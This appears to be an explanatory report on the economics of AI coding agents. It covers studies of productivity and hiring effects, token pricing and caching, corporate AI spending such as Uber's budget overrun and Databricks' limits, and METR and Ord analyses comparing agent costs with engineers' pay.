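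Demirer and colleagues reject the idea that people are switching to apps that suit them better, which could benefit users even if use is flat. Their reason is that a growing share of new apps fail to find even a small audience. On the Apple store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. On the Chrome store, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

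That argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of new apps has grown so much. The share of new Apple apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, so fewer apps reached ten ratings only if the number of new apps grew by less than half. By April 2026, that number had at least doubled. More new apps than before may therefore be finding a small audience, and some users may be better served, even though the average new app does worse and total ratings are flat.

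### Inside 718 firms

Most commercial software never appears in an app store or a public GitHub project. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) instead uses company records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records cover 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million work events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, calendar meetings and entries in Jira, a program for listing and assigning tasks.

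The researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing firms that had adopted AI tools with firms that had not yet done so or never did. They argue that the timing is close to accidental because legal checks, security approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others. They estimated separate effects for assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, and for agents:

| Effect of a firm's adoption | Assistants | Agents |
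|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

All three gains from agents are statistically significant, but for assistants only the gain in commits is. The figures are lower than those for individual GitHub developers, probably because they are averages over everyone in the firm, including people who never opened the tool.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the Jira issues that firms resolved, which happens once the code is running in the live product, and the completed "epics", which are groups of issues that make up a whole feature or project. Both counts rose slightly after adoption, by amounts that could be chance. For agents, the data rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%. If the estimated coding gains are right, at most two-fifths of the gain in lines of code and about half of the gain in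 pull requests led to more finished work, and the true share could be zero.

Output could have grown without a rise in the count if issues had become larger. The researchers used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average did not change. This check depends on how well issue descriptions capture the work involved, but it makes it less likely that a large gain went unmeasured because issues grew.

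Chen and Stratton trace the loss to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes had to go back for revision. This is more direct evidence of a bottleneck than the GitHub figures, because it shows work slowing at a particular stage. It also implies that some of the agents' extra output was of lower quality when it reached reviewers. The reviewers' added time is a further cost.

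In January 2026, when an earlier version of the study had found no significant rise in features shipped, Jellyfish suggested two other explanations: firms were cautiously giving AI their low-risk work, such as old bugs and maintenance, and engineers were spending the time they saved on testing or clearing technical debt. Those uses could be worth a good deal without producing more features.

### Fewer hires instead of more software

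A firm can also use its productivity gain to produce the same software with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in its number of engineers, so a substantial cut in engineering jobs is still possible.

Hiring changes before headcount does. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,414 large firms that already stored their code with GitHub. These firms reviewed their GitHub contracts on schedules set before Copilot's business version existed, and they were more likely to buy Copilot once their review was due. The researchers used the review dates to separate Copilot's effect from firms' reasons for choosing it.

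Among firms that bought Copilot because of the timing of their review, it had cut technical hiring by 29% a year after the review, from about 55 hires a quarter to 39. The drop was concentrated among junior software engineers, whose hiring fell by roughly 40%. Layoffs did not rise, and technical headcount did not measurably change. These firms had an average of 8,000 staff, so the lost hires come to less than 1% of the workforce over a year, and a study of total employment like Chen and Stratton's could easily miss them.

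If these firms produced as much software as they would have with the extra hires, Copilot saved them wages, and a count of releases would not show that saving. But Raymond and Dillon did not measure software output, so the firms may have produced less. Their data end in June 2025 and mostly reflect autocomplete and chat. They also found that firms that adopted Copilot early had already been hiring faster. If the same is true of the firms in the Jellyfish data, Chen and Stratton may have overestimated the gains in code and output.

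### An 8% rise at DX's customers

DX's *AI productivity gains* reports a smaller gain in pull requests than the other company studies do. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, followed more than 400 of its customers for 16 months. Their use of AI tools rose 65% on average, while pull requests rose just under 8% at the median company and about 11% on average.

DX included only companies with more than 100 engineers where over 75% of developers used AI tools each month, and it excluded those going through mergers or stock-market listings. Selecting companies with high adoption should favour large gains. But DX had no comparison group, so the 8% also includes the effects of everything else that changed at these companies. Hiring freezes or new priorities, for example, could have raised or lowered it.

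DX's main explanation is that developers spend only about 14% of their time writing code, a figure from a Microsoft study. If AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, a developer would have time for about 16% more work. Halving coding time would give 7.5%, close to what DX found. Gains can exceed 16%, though, because agents also run tests, trace bugs and write documentation. At the customer-support company that set out to double its output, pull requests rose by far more than 16%.

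A pull request has to go through further steps before it becomes finished software. DX warns of "false velocity", in which companies celebrate more pull requests without asking whether their products are improving faster. The pull request counts in DX's own study don't measure how fast products improve either.

### Where the bottleneck could loosen

Newer tools already handle some of the later steps between writing code and releasing it. Demirer and colleagues found that agents working alone opened pull requests equal to 72% of a developer's earlier total, but made commits equal to only 34%. Tools that could also review changes reliably would reduce the backlog that Chen and Stratton found at the review stage. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026 and Demirer and colleagues' GitHub data end around the start of February, so neither study covers the stronger models released since.

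Firms can also change how people work, as the customer-support company did when it rebuilt its review process. That may have prevented the slowdown that other firms experienced, but without records of what the company shipped, nobody can tell how much of the doubling reached customers.

Faster review would probably help software written for a company's own staff the most, because that software already has users waiting for it. An internal tool that saves accountants an hour a week is valuable, but it never appears in an app store, so the benefit wouldn't show up in counts of releases or downloads. A new phone app also has to compete for people's attention, and automating code review doesn't increase the time they spend on their phones.

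## What do companies pay to run the tools?

A firm pays for the tokens an agent uses whether or not the code reaches a customer. The bill depends on how many tokens the agent reads and writes and on the price of each type of token. Within one model, the most expensive type can cost a hundred times as much as the cheapest.

### One task at list prices

Anthropic charges slightly more than the input price to store new input for reuse (a "cache write") and much less to re-read it (a "cache read"). The model's reasoning counts as output. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gives the company's prices in dollars per million tokens. Fable 5.2 is its strongest model on general sale, and Opus 5.5 is the one it recommends for most coding:

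| | Input | Cache write (kept 5 minutes) | Cache read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $5 | $0.20 | $20 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 | $0.20 | $40 |

Take the earlier example of a job of forty requests, which starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 a step, and suppose the model writes 500 tokens in reply to each request. With caching, the job costs:

| | Tokens | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
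|---|---|---|---|
| Cache writes | 98,000 | $0.49 | $0.98 |
| Cache reads | 2,262,000 | $0.45 | $0.45 |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Total | 2,380,000 | $1.34 | $2.23 |

Without the cache, the job would cost $9.84 on Opus 5.5. With the cache, Fable 5.2 costs two-thirds more than Opus 5.5, rather than twice as much, because cache reads cost the same on both models.

This saving is easy to lose because, for customers who pay by the token, the cache expires after five minutes by default, according to Anthropic. If the developer takes a ten-minute phone call near the end of this job, the server has to store about 98,000 tokens again, which costs $0.49 instead of $0.02. Switching models in the middle of a job also forces the server to store the tokens again. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely quotes a company founder whose colleague spent about $10,000 in a week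 because of a caching mistake.

Long conversations are expensive even when the cache works. Five such jobs in one conversation of 200 requests would cost $12.77 on Opus 5.5, compared with $6.71 in five separate conversations. Cache reads make up 68% of the cost of the single conversation. *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026) found a similar share in real use, where cache reads were 67% of the cost of 8,002 turns with the older model Fable 5, when Anthropic charged $1 per million tokens for them.

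Companies also pay for failed attempts. If an agent succeeds half the time, the firm pays for two attempts per success on average, or $2.68 for the forty-request job. A model with higher token prices can therefore cost less per success if it fails less often. On FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether AI-written changes are good enough to merge, Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 a task at a high setting for effort, meaning how much the model reasons. Opus 5.5 has lower token prices, but it cost $12.82 a task at its maximum setting for nearly the same score. At its maximum setting, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 a task and scored worse than it had one setting lower.

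Technical debt may raise the bill as well as slow developers down. Convective's *5 Ways Sloppy Code Inflates Your AI Bill* describes an experiment at the consultancy Thoughtworks in which an engineer split a 17,155-line file into smaller ones. An agent then needed 27,360 input tokens to make a change that had previously taken 159,564, a reduction of 83%. This was a single test on an unusually long file.

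### From flat fees to metered use

When customers pay a flat monthly fee, the supplier bears the cost of heavy use. That worked well enough for autocomplete, but an agent can run for hours. LeadDev's *Your AI-coding budget just got a lot more complicated* (2026) reports, citing internal documentation, that the cost of serving GitHub Copilot's customers nearly doubled between January and April 2026.

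Three suppliers changed their pricing within a few months of each other. GitHub announced that it would charge for Copilot by use, through credits tied to tokens. OpenAI moved Codex to token-based prices in its business plans, and Cursor replaced request limits with monthly credits.

Anthropic still sells flat-fee subscriptions to individuals and teams. These include an allowance that resets every five hours and every week, and customers can choose to pay for use beyond it. Customers who run Claude Code through Anthropic's developer platform or a cloud provider pay for every token. When Anthropic cut the cache-read price for Fable 5.1 by 75% in September, customers who paid by the token saved money, but paddo notes that some subscribers complained of using up their five-hour allowance in 15 to 20 minutes.

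Budgets are harder to set when vendors charge by use, because companies can no longer calculate the cost from the number of employees. In ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026), Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain says token costs at the large businesses she advises had been doubling almost every other month. At $200 per developer per month, a company with 20,000 developers pays $4 million a month, which she says no manager had planned for.

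### How widely bills vary

Anthropic more than doubled its published figure for the average cost of using Claude Code on April 16, 2026, according to Landymore's *The Economics of Using AI to Churn Out Code Are Looking Worse*. At the time of the Sonnet 4 model in 2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put the cost at $6 per developer per day, and below $12 for 90% of users. The guidance now gives $13 per active day, and below $30 for 90% of users.

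The monthly cost rose faster than the daily cost, from $50–60 to $150–250. Dividing the monthly cost by the daily cost gives about nine days of use a month in the old guidance and 12 to 19 in the new, so developers were probably using the tool on more days and more heavily on each. But the old monthly figure assumed Sonnet 4, a mid-priced model, so some of the rise may come from developers choosing more expensive models.

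Gergely talked to developers at 15 businesses in the spring of 2026 and found a much wider range:

| Business | Spending on AI tools |
|---|---|
| Games studio, about 5,000 people | Has not rolled out Claude Code, because $200 a month per developer seems too much |
| Finance company, about 2,000 people | $100 limit per user, which people use up in 3–5 working days |
| Infrastructure company, about 700 people | Heaviest users mostly at or below $1,000 a week |
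| AI start-up, seven developers | $3,000 a month each, up from $200 six months earlier |
| Financial technology company, about 5,000 people | Some developers spend $500 a day |

These anecdotes come from anonymous staff, and people with alarming bills may have been more willing to talk. Still, at 20 working days a month, $500 a day comes to $10,000, fifty times what the games studio refused to pay. Large customers do not always pay less per token. Gergely heard of discounts from Cursor that start at 5% once spending passes $1 million, but companies that spend over $5 million a year with Anthropic had received none.

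An average also hides how unevenly staff use the tools. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Coding Agents Drive Up Token Costs* (2026) summarizes an article in which the top 5% of users generate most of the consumption, and the heaviest use about 450 times as much as the lightest on the same license. HPE, the computer maker that produced the article, sells equipment for running models in-house, so it gains if firms worry about usage-based bills. But if use is anywhere near that uneven, a pilot with a few enthusiasts will badly overestimate the cost of a wider rollout, while one with average staff could miss the people who will account for most of the bill.

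### The rise and retreat of tokenmaxxing

In early 2026 some employers treated heavy use as a sign of good work, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. ABC News reports that Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded token use. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year was not using $250,000 of tokens. Nvidia makes most of its money from the chips that process tokens. In performance reviews at one of the companies Gergely contacted, managers rated developers on their use of AI.

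Tokens are an even worse measure of output than pull requests, because they count what a developer consumes. A developer who gives an agent five jobs in one long conversation uses about 44 million tokens, compared with 12 million if she starts a new conversation for each job. Her score on a token leaderboard would be nearly four times as high for the same work. According to Gergely, some developers ran agents only to improve their position on these leaderboards.

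Enthusiasm had faded by the summer, which ABC News attributes to costs rising faster than productivity. InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026) repeats Jellyfish data from TechCrunch showing that the developers who use AI most are twice as productive as others but use ten times as many tokens. If that comparison holds, they use about five times as many tokens per unit of output. The extra tokens weren't necessarily wasted, since heavy users may take on harder work.

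Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, says in Axios' *Databricks rolls out AI spend controls* (2026) that he has seen companies accidentally go from spending almost nothing to spending tens of millions of dollars a month. InternetUA repeats a report of a $500 million Claude bill at a firm whose managers forgot to set limits. That report deserves much less weight than Wendell's account because the firm is anonymous and the sum is extraordinary.

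### Uber's 2026 budget

Uber gave its engineers Claude Code in December 2025 and encouraged them to use it, partly through leaderboards. Huxiu's *大厂让程序员卷AI，4个月烧掉全年预算，CTO懵了* (2026) reports that four months later Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told management the company had spent its entire 2026 budget for AI tools. By then 95% of engineers used AI coding tools every month, at a cost of $500 to $2,000 each, several times Anthropic's average.

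Huxiu estimates Uber's four-month bill at $24 million, assuming 6,000 engineers each spent $1,000 a month. Uber has not disclosed its budget, according to *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？* (江瀚视野, 2026), which also reports that the company has since limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool. Someone who used both Claude Code and Cursor could still spend $3,000 a month, and could ask for more, so the limit mainly restrains the heaviest users.

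Naga said in August that tokenmaxxing was coming to an end (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber’s tech chief says the AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ era is ending*). Uber had improved its caching, changed the default models and shown engineers their hourly AI costs, according to CFi.CN's *优步数月烧完2026 AI预算 CTO称Tokenmaxxing时代结束* (2026). Sina Finance's *尽管使用量激增，优步仍削减人工智能成本* (2026) cites an Uber engineer's blog post, which reported that weekly requests to agents were 9.4 times their February level, but total AI spending had not risen since April. For the same models, the cost per thousand requests was almost 34% below its April peak.

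These figures have different starting points, which makes the achievement look larger than it was. If each request costs 34% less, a constant budget pays for about 1.5 times as many requests. The rest of the ninefold rise must have come before spending leveled off in April, or from moving work to cheaper models. If Uber kept spending at the average rate of the first four months, it would still spend three times its original budget over the year. The cut in costs that *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) describes is a cut in the cost of each request, not in total spending.

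### Cheaper defaults and softer limits

About half of the businesses Gergely contacted had decided not to curb spending until they knew what the tools were worth. The others mostly set limits or steered developers to cheaper models. At one software company of about 2,000 people, changing the default model cut costs by 30%. But an e-commerce company banned its developers from using cheaper models for coding because a small error in the live product could take hours to fix.

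Databricks describes its approach in *How Databricks manages its own coding agent spend* (Agrawal, Cao and colleagues). It has thousands of engineers who use coding agents, and it sends all their requests through one control system, which it also sells. It first gave each engineer a single monthly spending limit. Between 500 and 1,000 engineers reached the limit every month and had to ask for an increase. Each increase was permanent, so an engineer who needed more for one expensive project kept the higher limit afterwards.

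The single limit was doing two jobs badly. To catch an automated process that starts a hundred agents by mistake, a limit has to be low, but a low limit keeps interrupting ordinary work. Databricks now stops each engineer at whichever of two amounts is lower:

*limit = min(spending so far + one daily increment, monthly maximum)*

In an example with invented figures, an engineer has a monthly maximum of $2,000 and a daily increment of $150. If she has spent $600 when the day begins, the system stops her at $750. She can continue by clicking a button to confirm that she meant to spend the money, which a runaway program can't do. If she begins the day at $1,950, the system stops her at $2,000, and she needs her manager's approval to continue. That approval lasts only as long as the project.

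Agrawal and colleagues expect few engineers to reach the limits now, and they say the aim was never to reduce AI use. The limits therefore protect against accidents more than they lower the ordinary bill. To lower that bill, Databricks changed how its agents work. Databricks' *Managing AI Coding Costs at Scale* (2026) reports that tuning the cache settings and the software around the model cut generated tokens and their costs by almost 50%, with no visible loss of quality. In December, EconoTimes' *Databricks says coding agent changes cut AI costs by about half* reported another cut of about 50% from lower effort settings and lighter software, with comparable quality on the company's own benchmark. The two savings may overlap, so they may not combine to 75%. Both figures come from Databricks, which gains customers when firms believe they can control costs, but agents left on default settings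 plausibly waste a lot of tokens.

### Will the bill pass the salary?

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, predicted in June that AI coding costs will overtake the average developer's salary by 2028. Its analyst Nitish Tyagi expects light users to become regular ones, and suppliers to raise prices as they try to recover their investment and make a profit. Gartner's announcement does not specify the salary, the country, or the current cost of a developer's tools.

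How much the average bill would have to grow to match a developer's pay depends heavily on the salary used. The middle of Anthropic's current range is $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. That would have to grow tenfold to reach $24,000 a year, which Huxiu treats as close to a junior developer's pay in some countries. The infrastructure founder whom Gergely quotes pays engineers $200,000 to $400,000 in cash. To reach even $200,000, the average bill would have to grow 83-fold, or double more than six times. To do so during 2028, it would have to double about every three to five months from June 2026.

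Bills were growing faster than that at some firms in the spring. Wang described them doubling every two months, and at that rate they would pass $200,000 in a little over a year. Anthropic's daily figure took at least nine months to go from $6 to $13, and at that pace the same growth would take more than four years. Uber's spending has not grown since April.

Prices have also moved against the forecast so far. Vonk (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5* that the model's input and output prices are 20% lower than those of Opus 5, and its cache-read price is 60% lower. The forty-request job costs $1.34 on Opus 5.5 and would have cost $2.24 on Opus 5. Suppliers could still raise prices, and cheaper tokens may lead developers to use more of them.

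Gartner's *How to Plan for Escalating AI Token Costs* mentions bills of $100 or even $1,000 a month per developer, and raises only as a question whether they will start to rival salaries. A bill of $1,000 a month is $12,000 a year, far below an American engineer's pay. Huang, who has every reason to encourage spending, advised using tokens worth half a salary. Gartner also advises companies on how to control these costs, and its forecast is less likely to come true if its clients follow that advice.

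Landymore reports that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said his team's computing already costs far more than its staff. That figure probably includes much more than coding tools, because his team does AI research. The developers who spend $500 a day are a better example. Over 240 working days, their tokens would cost $120,000, which is more than many developers earn in a year. For the forecast to hold for an average developer in a high-wage country, almost every developer would have to spend that much within about two years, and the companies with the largest bills are already trying to prevent that.

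## Is AI work getting cheaper or dearer compared with human work?

Engineers' pay changes slowly, so the comparison depends mostly on the price of AI work. The price of a task that models can already do is falling very fast. But suppliers keep releasing models that can attempt harder tasks, and getting the best results on those tasks can take far more computing.

### The price of a fixed result

Roodman and Bye (2026) measured how fast the price of a given level of AI performance is falling in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. For five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, they found the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates. The price of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $0.30 a question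 when it scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

Prices fall fastest, by 66% a quarter, just after a model first reaches a given score. Two years later they fall about half as fast. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because suppliers can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

None of the five benchmarks tests programming. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an MIT study, included software engineering and found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the milestone, so no single rate fits every kind of work. Even if prices fell only fivefold, a job that costs $10 today would cost $2 in a year.

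The MIT study also found that much of the progress in top scores came from using more expensive models. A firm that always buys the newest model for its hardest work may therefore never spend less per task.

### METR's time horizon

Comparing AI with human labor requires a common unit, and the best-known one is METR's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It runs an agent on each task six times, fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and takes the horizon as the task length at which that chance is 50%.

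GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, measured by how long the tasks take people. Agents usually finish several times faster. The people timed came to each task without background knowledge, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours' work by a new hire, not by someone who has maintained the program for years.

METR (2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the recent pace is faster. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the plausible range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and in November it added longer and more open-ended tasks.

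The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. A consistent error in those times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

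### Ord's hourly cost

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, asked in December 2025 what this progress costs. If the horizon triples each year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, AI costs the same relative to people as before. If the cost rises faster, agents become less competitive with people even as they become more capable. METR's headline figures can't show whether costs are rising faster than the horizon, because METR aims to measure each model's best performance and lets agents run until their results stop improving.

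In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its horizon divided by the human hours the task takes. He estimated it from a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with the money spent on a task. The engineers' line is nearly straight, at about $120 an hour. The agents' curves rise steeply and then flatten, so each extra dollar eventually buys very little:

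| | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (90-minute tasks) |
| Engineer | $120 | $120 |

At these rates, GPT-5 cost about $10 for the 45-minute task and $240 for the two-hour one, or about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concluded that real use of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

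Ord acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that its figures for GPT-5 and o3 could be several times too high, because METR had estimated OpenAI's costs from those of o1, an older and expensive model. He also did not plot hourly cost against release date, so his evidence for a trend over time is indirect.

### What successful runs cost

An analyst replying to Ord in 2026 used METR's published records of individual runs. For each model, the analyst took completed tasks close in length to the model's horizon, estimated the cost of each run from its token count, and divided that by what a person would have cost. The median was about 3% of the human cost, or $3.60 an hour at Ord's rate for an engineer, and it did not rise from one model to the next.

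The analyst then counted a run as a success only if it cost less than a set fraction of human pay. Since 2024, horizons had doubled about every three months both with no cap and with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, which is $3.75 an hour at Ord's rate. If high spending were driving the trend, the tight cap should have slowed it.

The two disagree mainly because Ord divides a spending limit by the horizon. The limit applies to every task, including some much longer than the horizon, and successes on those long tasks help to raise the horizon. GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 a task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its median successful run on tasks of that length cost $1.29. The analyst estimates that Ord's method overstates the cost of a typical success by a factor of 9 to 64.

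The reply has weaknesses too. Models probably succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length, so the 3% may not hold for a firm's whole workload. The analyst had only a total token count for each run, so he or she priced all tokens at the average of the input and output rates, though a few runs with recorded costs gave similar results. METR also ran different models with different software around them, which affects token use.

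Failed runs matter most for a buyer. Suppose a firm gives an agent ten two-hour tasks, and the agent completes five for $3 each. If the firm stops the other five at $20 each, it spends $115, or $23 per success. If it lets each run to $240, Ord's figure for GPT-5, it spends $243 per success, slightly more than an engineer would cost. When the analyst included METR's failed runs, early reasoning models such as o1 and o3 became more expensive, but costs still showed no upward trend overall.

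The reply therefore has better evidence on the trend, because it uses the cost of actual runs and more recent models. Ord's figures are a better guide to what happens when a firm keeps paying for runs that won't succeed. Neither analysis covers the strongest models now on sale.

A new model that is too expensive at first may not stay that way for long. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes this point in response to a related argument by Ord. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a task that costs ten times too much becomes affordable in about 11 months. If they fall fivefold a year, it takes about 17 months.

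### Paying for failed attempts

The comparison with an engineer depends on how often AI agents fail. Ord (2025) showed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's results fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. The chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon, which is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. With a one-hour horizon, an agent succeeds on a *t*-hour task with probability 2^−*t*, so it needs 2^*t* attempts on average.

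Suppose each attempt costs $13 per hour of task length, Ord's lower figure for GPT-5, plus $30 for an engineer to spend a quarter of an hour checking the result. Then

*expected cost per success = 2^t × (13t + 30)*

while an engineer costs 120*t*. The last two columns change one assumption each:

| Task length | Engineer | Agent, one-hour horizon | Same agent, free tokens | Agent, two-hour horizon |
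|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $120 | $86 | $60 | $61 |
| 2 hours | $240 | $224 | $120 | $112 |
| 3 hours | $360 | $552 | $240 | $195 |
| 4 hours | $480 | $1,312 | $480 | $328 |

The agent with the one-hour horizon is cheaper than the engineer only on tasks between about 23 minutes and 2 hours 10 minutes. On shorter tasks, the check costs more than the agent saves, and on longer ones the agent fails too often. Free tokens would raise the upper limit only to four hours, because the firm would still pay for the checks. Doubling the horizon would raise it to about 5 hours 25 minutes with no cut in price. For long tasks, growth in horizons is therefore more valuable than the fall in token prices.

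Stakenborg's *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive calculator, uses a similar model. In a version from early 2026, Stakenborg assumed a five-hour horizon, an engineer at $150 an hour and $0.22 for each step the agent takes. The agent would cost half as much as the engineer on an eight-hour task and about 1.4 times as much on a 16-hour one. Stakenborg counted the cost of human review once per task rather than once per attempt, which lowers the agent's estimated cost.

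The result is sensitive to the assumed failure rate. Gus Hamilton's reanalysis of the METR data suggests that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Stakenborg added this option to the calculator by replacing the exponent *t* with *t^κ*, where *κ* is between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. If *κ* is 0.9, the one-hour agent in the table would be cheaper than the engineer on tasks of up to about two and a half hours, and if *κ* is 0.6, on tasks of up to about five hours.

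Checking may also take longer on longer tasks. If it took 15 minutes per hour of task length, the agent would be cheaper only on tasks of up to about an hour and a half. Two of the model's assumptions count against the agent. One is that a failed attempt is worthless, though a developer can often finish a nearly complete one. The other is that the engineer always succeeds. METR's human times come mostly from successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that counting the failed ones would raise AI horizons by 28% to 47%.

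The weakest assumption is that every retry has the same chance of success. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent always completes one one-hour task, completes a second half the time and never completes a third, its average success rate is 50%, as in the table, but a firm that kept retrying would never finish the third task.

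The firm would do better to let the agent try each task once and give the failures to an engineer. That costs $43 for the attempt plus, for the half that fail, $120 for the engineer. The average is $103 per task, 14% less than using an engineer for everything. A second attempt isn't worthwhile, because a task that has failed once has only a one-in-six chance of succeeding next time, and it would need better than a one-in-three chance to justify another $43.

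### Where more spending buys little

METR (2026) measured costs directly on a hard research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, which is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which a person would achieve as much as the agent. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. Based on interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, which costs roughly $2,500.

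METR let six agents work alone on code that people had already improved many times. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each agent could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 produced no improvement beyond random variation. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and their expenditure horizons were at most $3,300. At METR's rate, a 1.5% gain from human work would cost about $3,750, so an agent that spent its full $10,000 on the same gain would cost more than two and a half times as much.

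Running the agent again would not necessarily double the gain. METR compares the agent to an apple picker who can reach only the low branches and so finds few apples on a second pass. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens would not have saved much. METR doubts that a more economical setup would have found bigger improvements. The Decoder notes that METR did not test the models released since, which may do better.

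Agents do worst on tasks whose success can't be checked automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in November METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. At that success rate, agents could not replace people on such work, however low the token price.

AI models also have much shorter time horizons on ordinary work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating METR's measurements to September 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon OpenAI reported for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, or from tasks that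 no one could have done.

If the failure rate is constant, an agent that succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks would succeed on half of tasks that take about 37 minutes. At $13 an hour for tokens and $30 for each check, that agent would cost slightly more than an engineer at every task length. At the $3.60 an hour for tokens that the reply to Ord implies, it would be cheaper than an engineer, but by at most about a sixth. Most of its cost would be the engineer's time spent checking its work.

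## Do the prices cover the cost of training the models?

These comparisons treat token prices as fixed, but prices may have to rise if they don't cover the full cost of developing and running the models.

A firm comparing the cost of an agent with that of an engineer should not add a separate amount for training the model. The supplier either recovers the training cost through its prices, in which case adding it would count it twice, or covers it with investors' money, in which case the firm never pays it.

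Society's account does include training, whoever pays for it. The share of the cost that falls on each job depends on how many jobs people give the model before a better one replaces it:

*cost per job = cost of serving the job + cost of developing the model / number of jobs*

A model that costs $1 billion to develop adds $1 to the average cost of each job if it does a billion jobs, and $10 if it does only 100 million. Once the model exists, one more job costs society only the serving cost, so a price above that can discourage worthwhile uses.

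Money already spent on training is a sunk cost. A supplier can't get it back by refusing to sell, so in a price war it may accept any price above the cost of serving the model. But a supplier that never recovers its training costs will eventually run out of money to train new models.

### The final run and the research behind it

Suppose a supplier trains a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. The run needs

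*10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours*

which costs about $140 million. That is a large sum for most companies, but Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged $184 million a day. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

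The final training run is only part of the cost of a model. Researchers also run many experiments to decide how to train it, and some full-sized runs fail. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. About $5 billion of that went to research and training, and the final runs of released models made up only a minority of this research and training spending.

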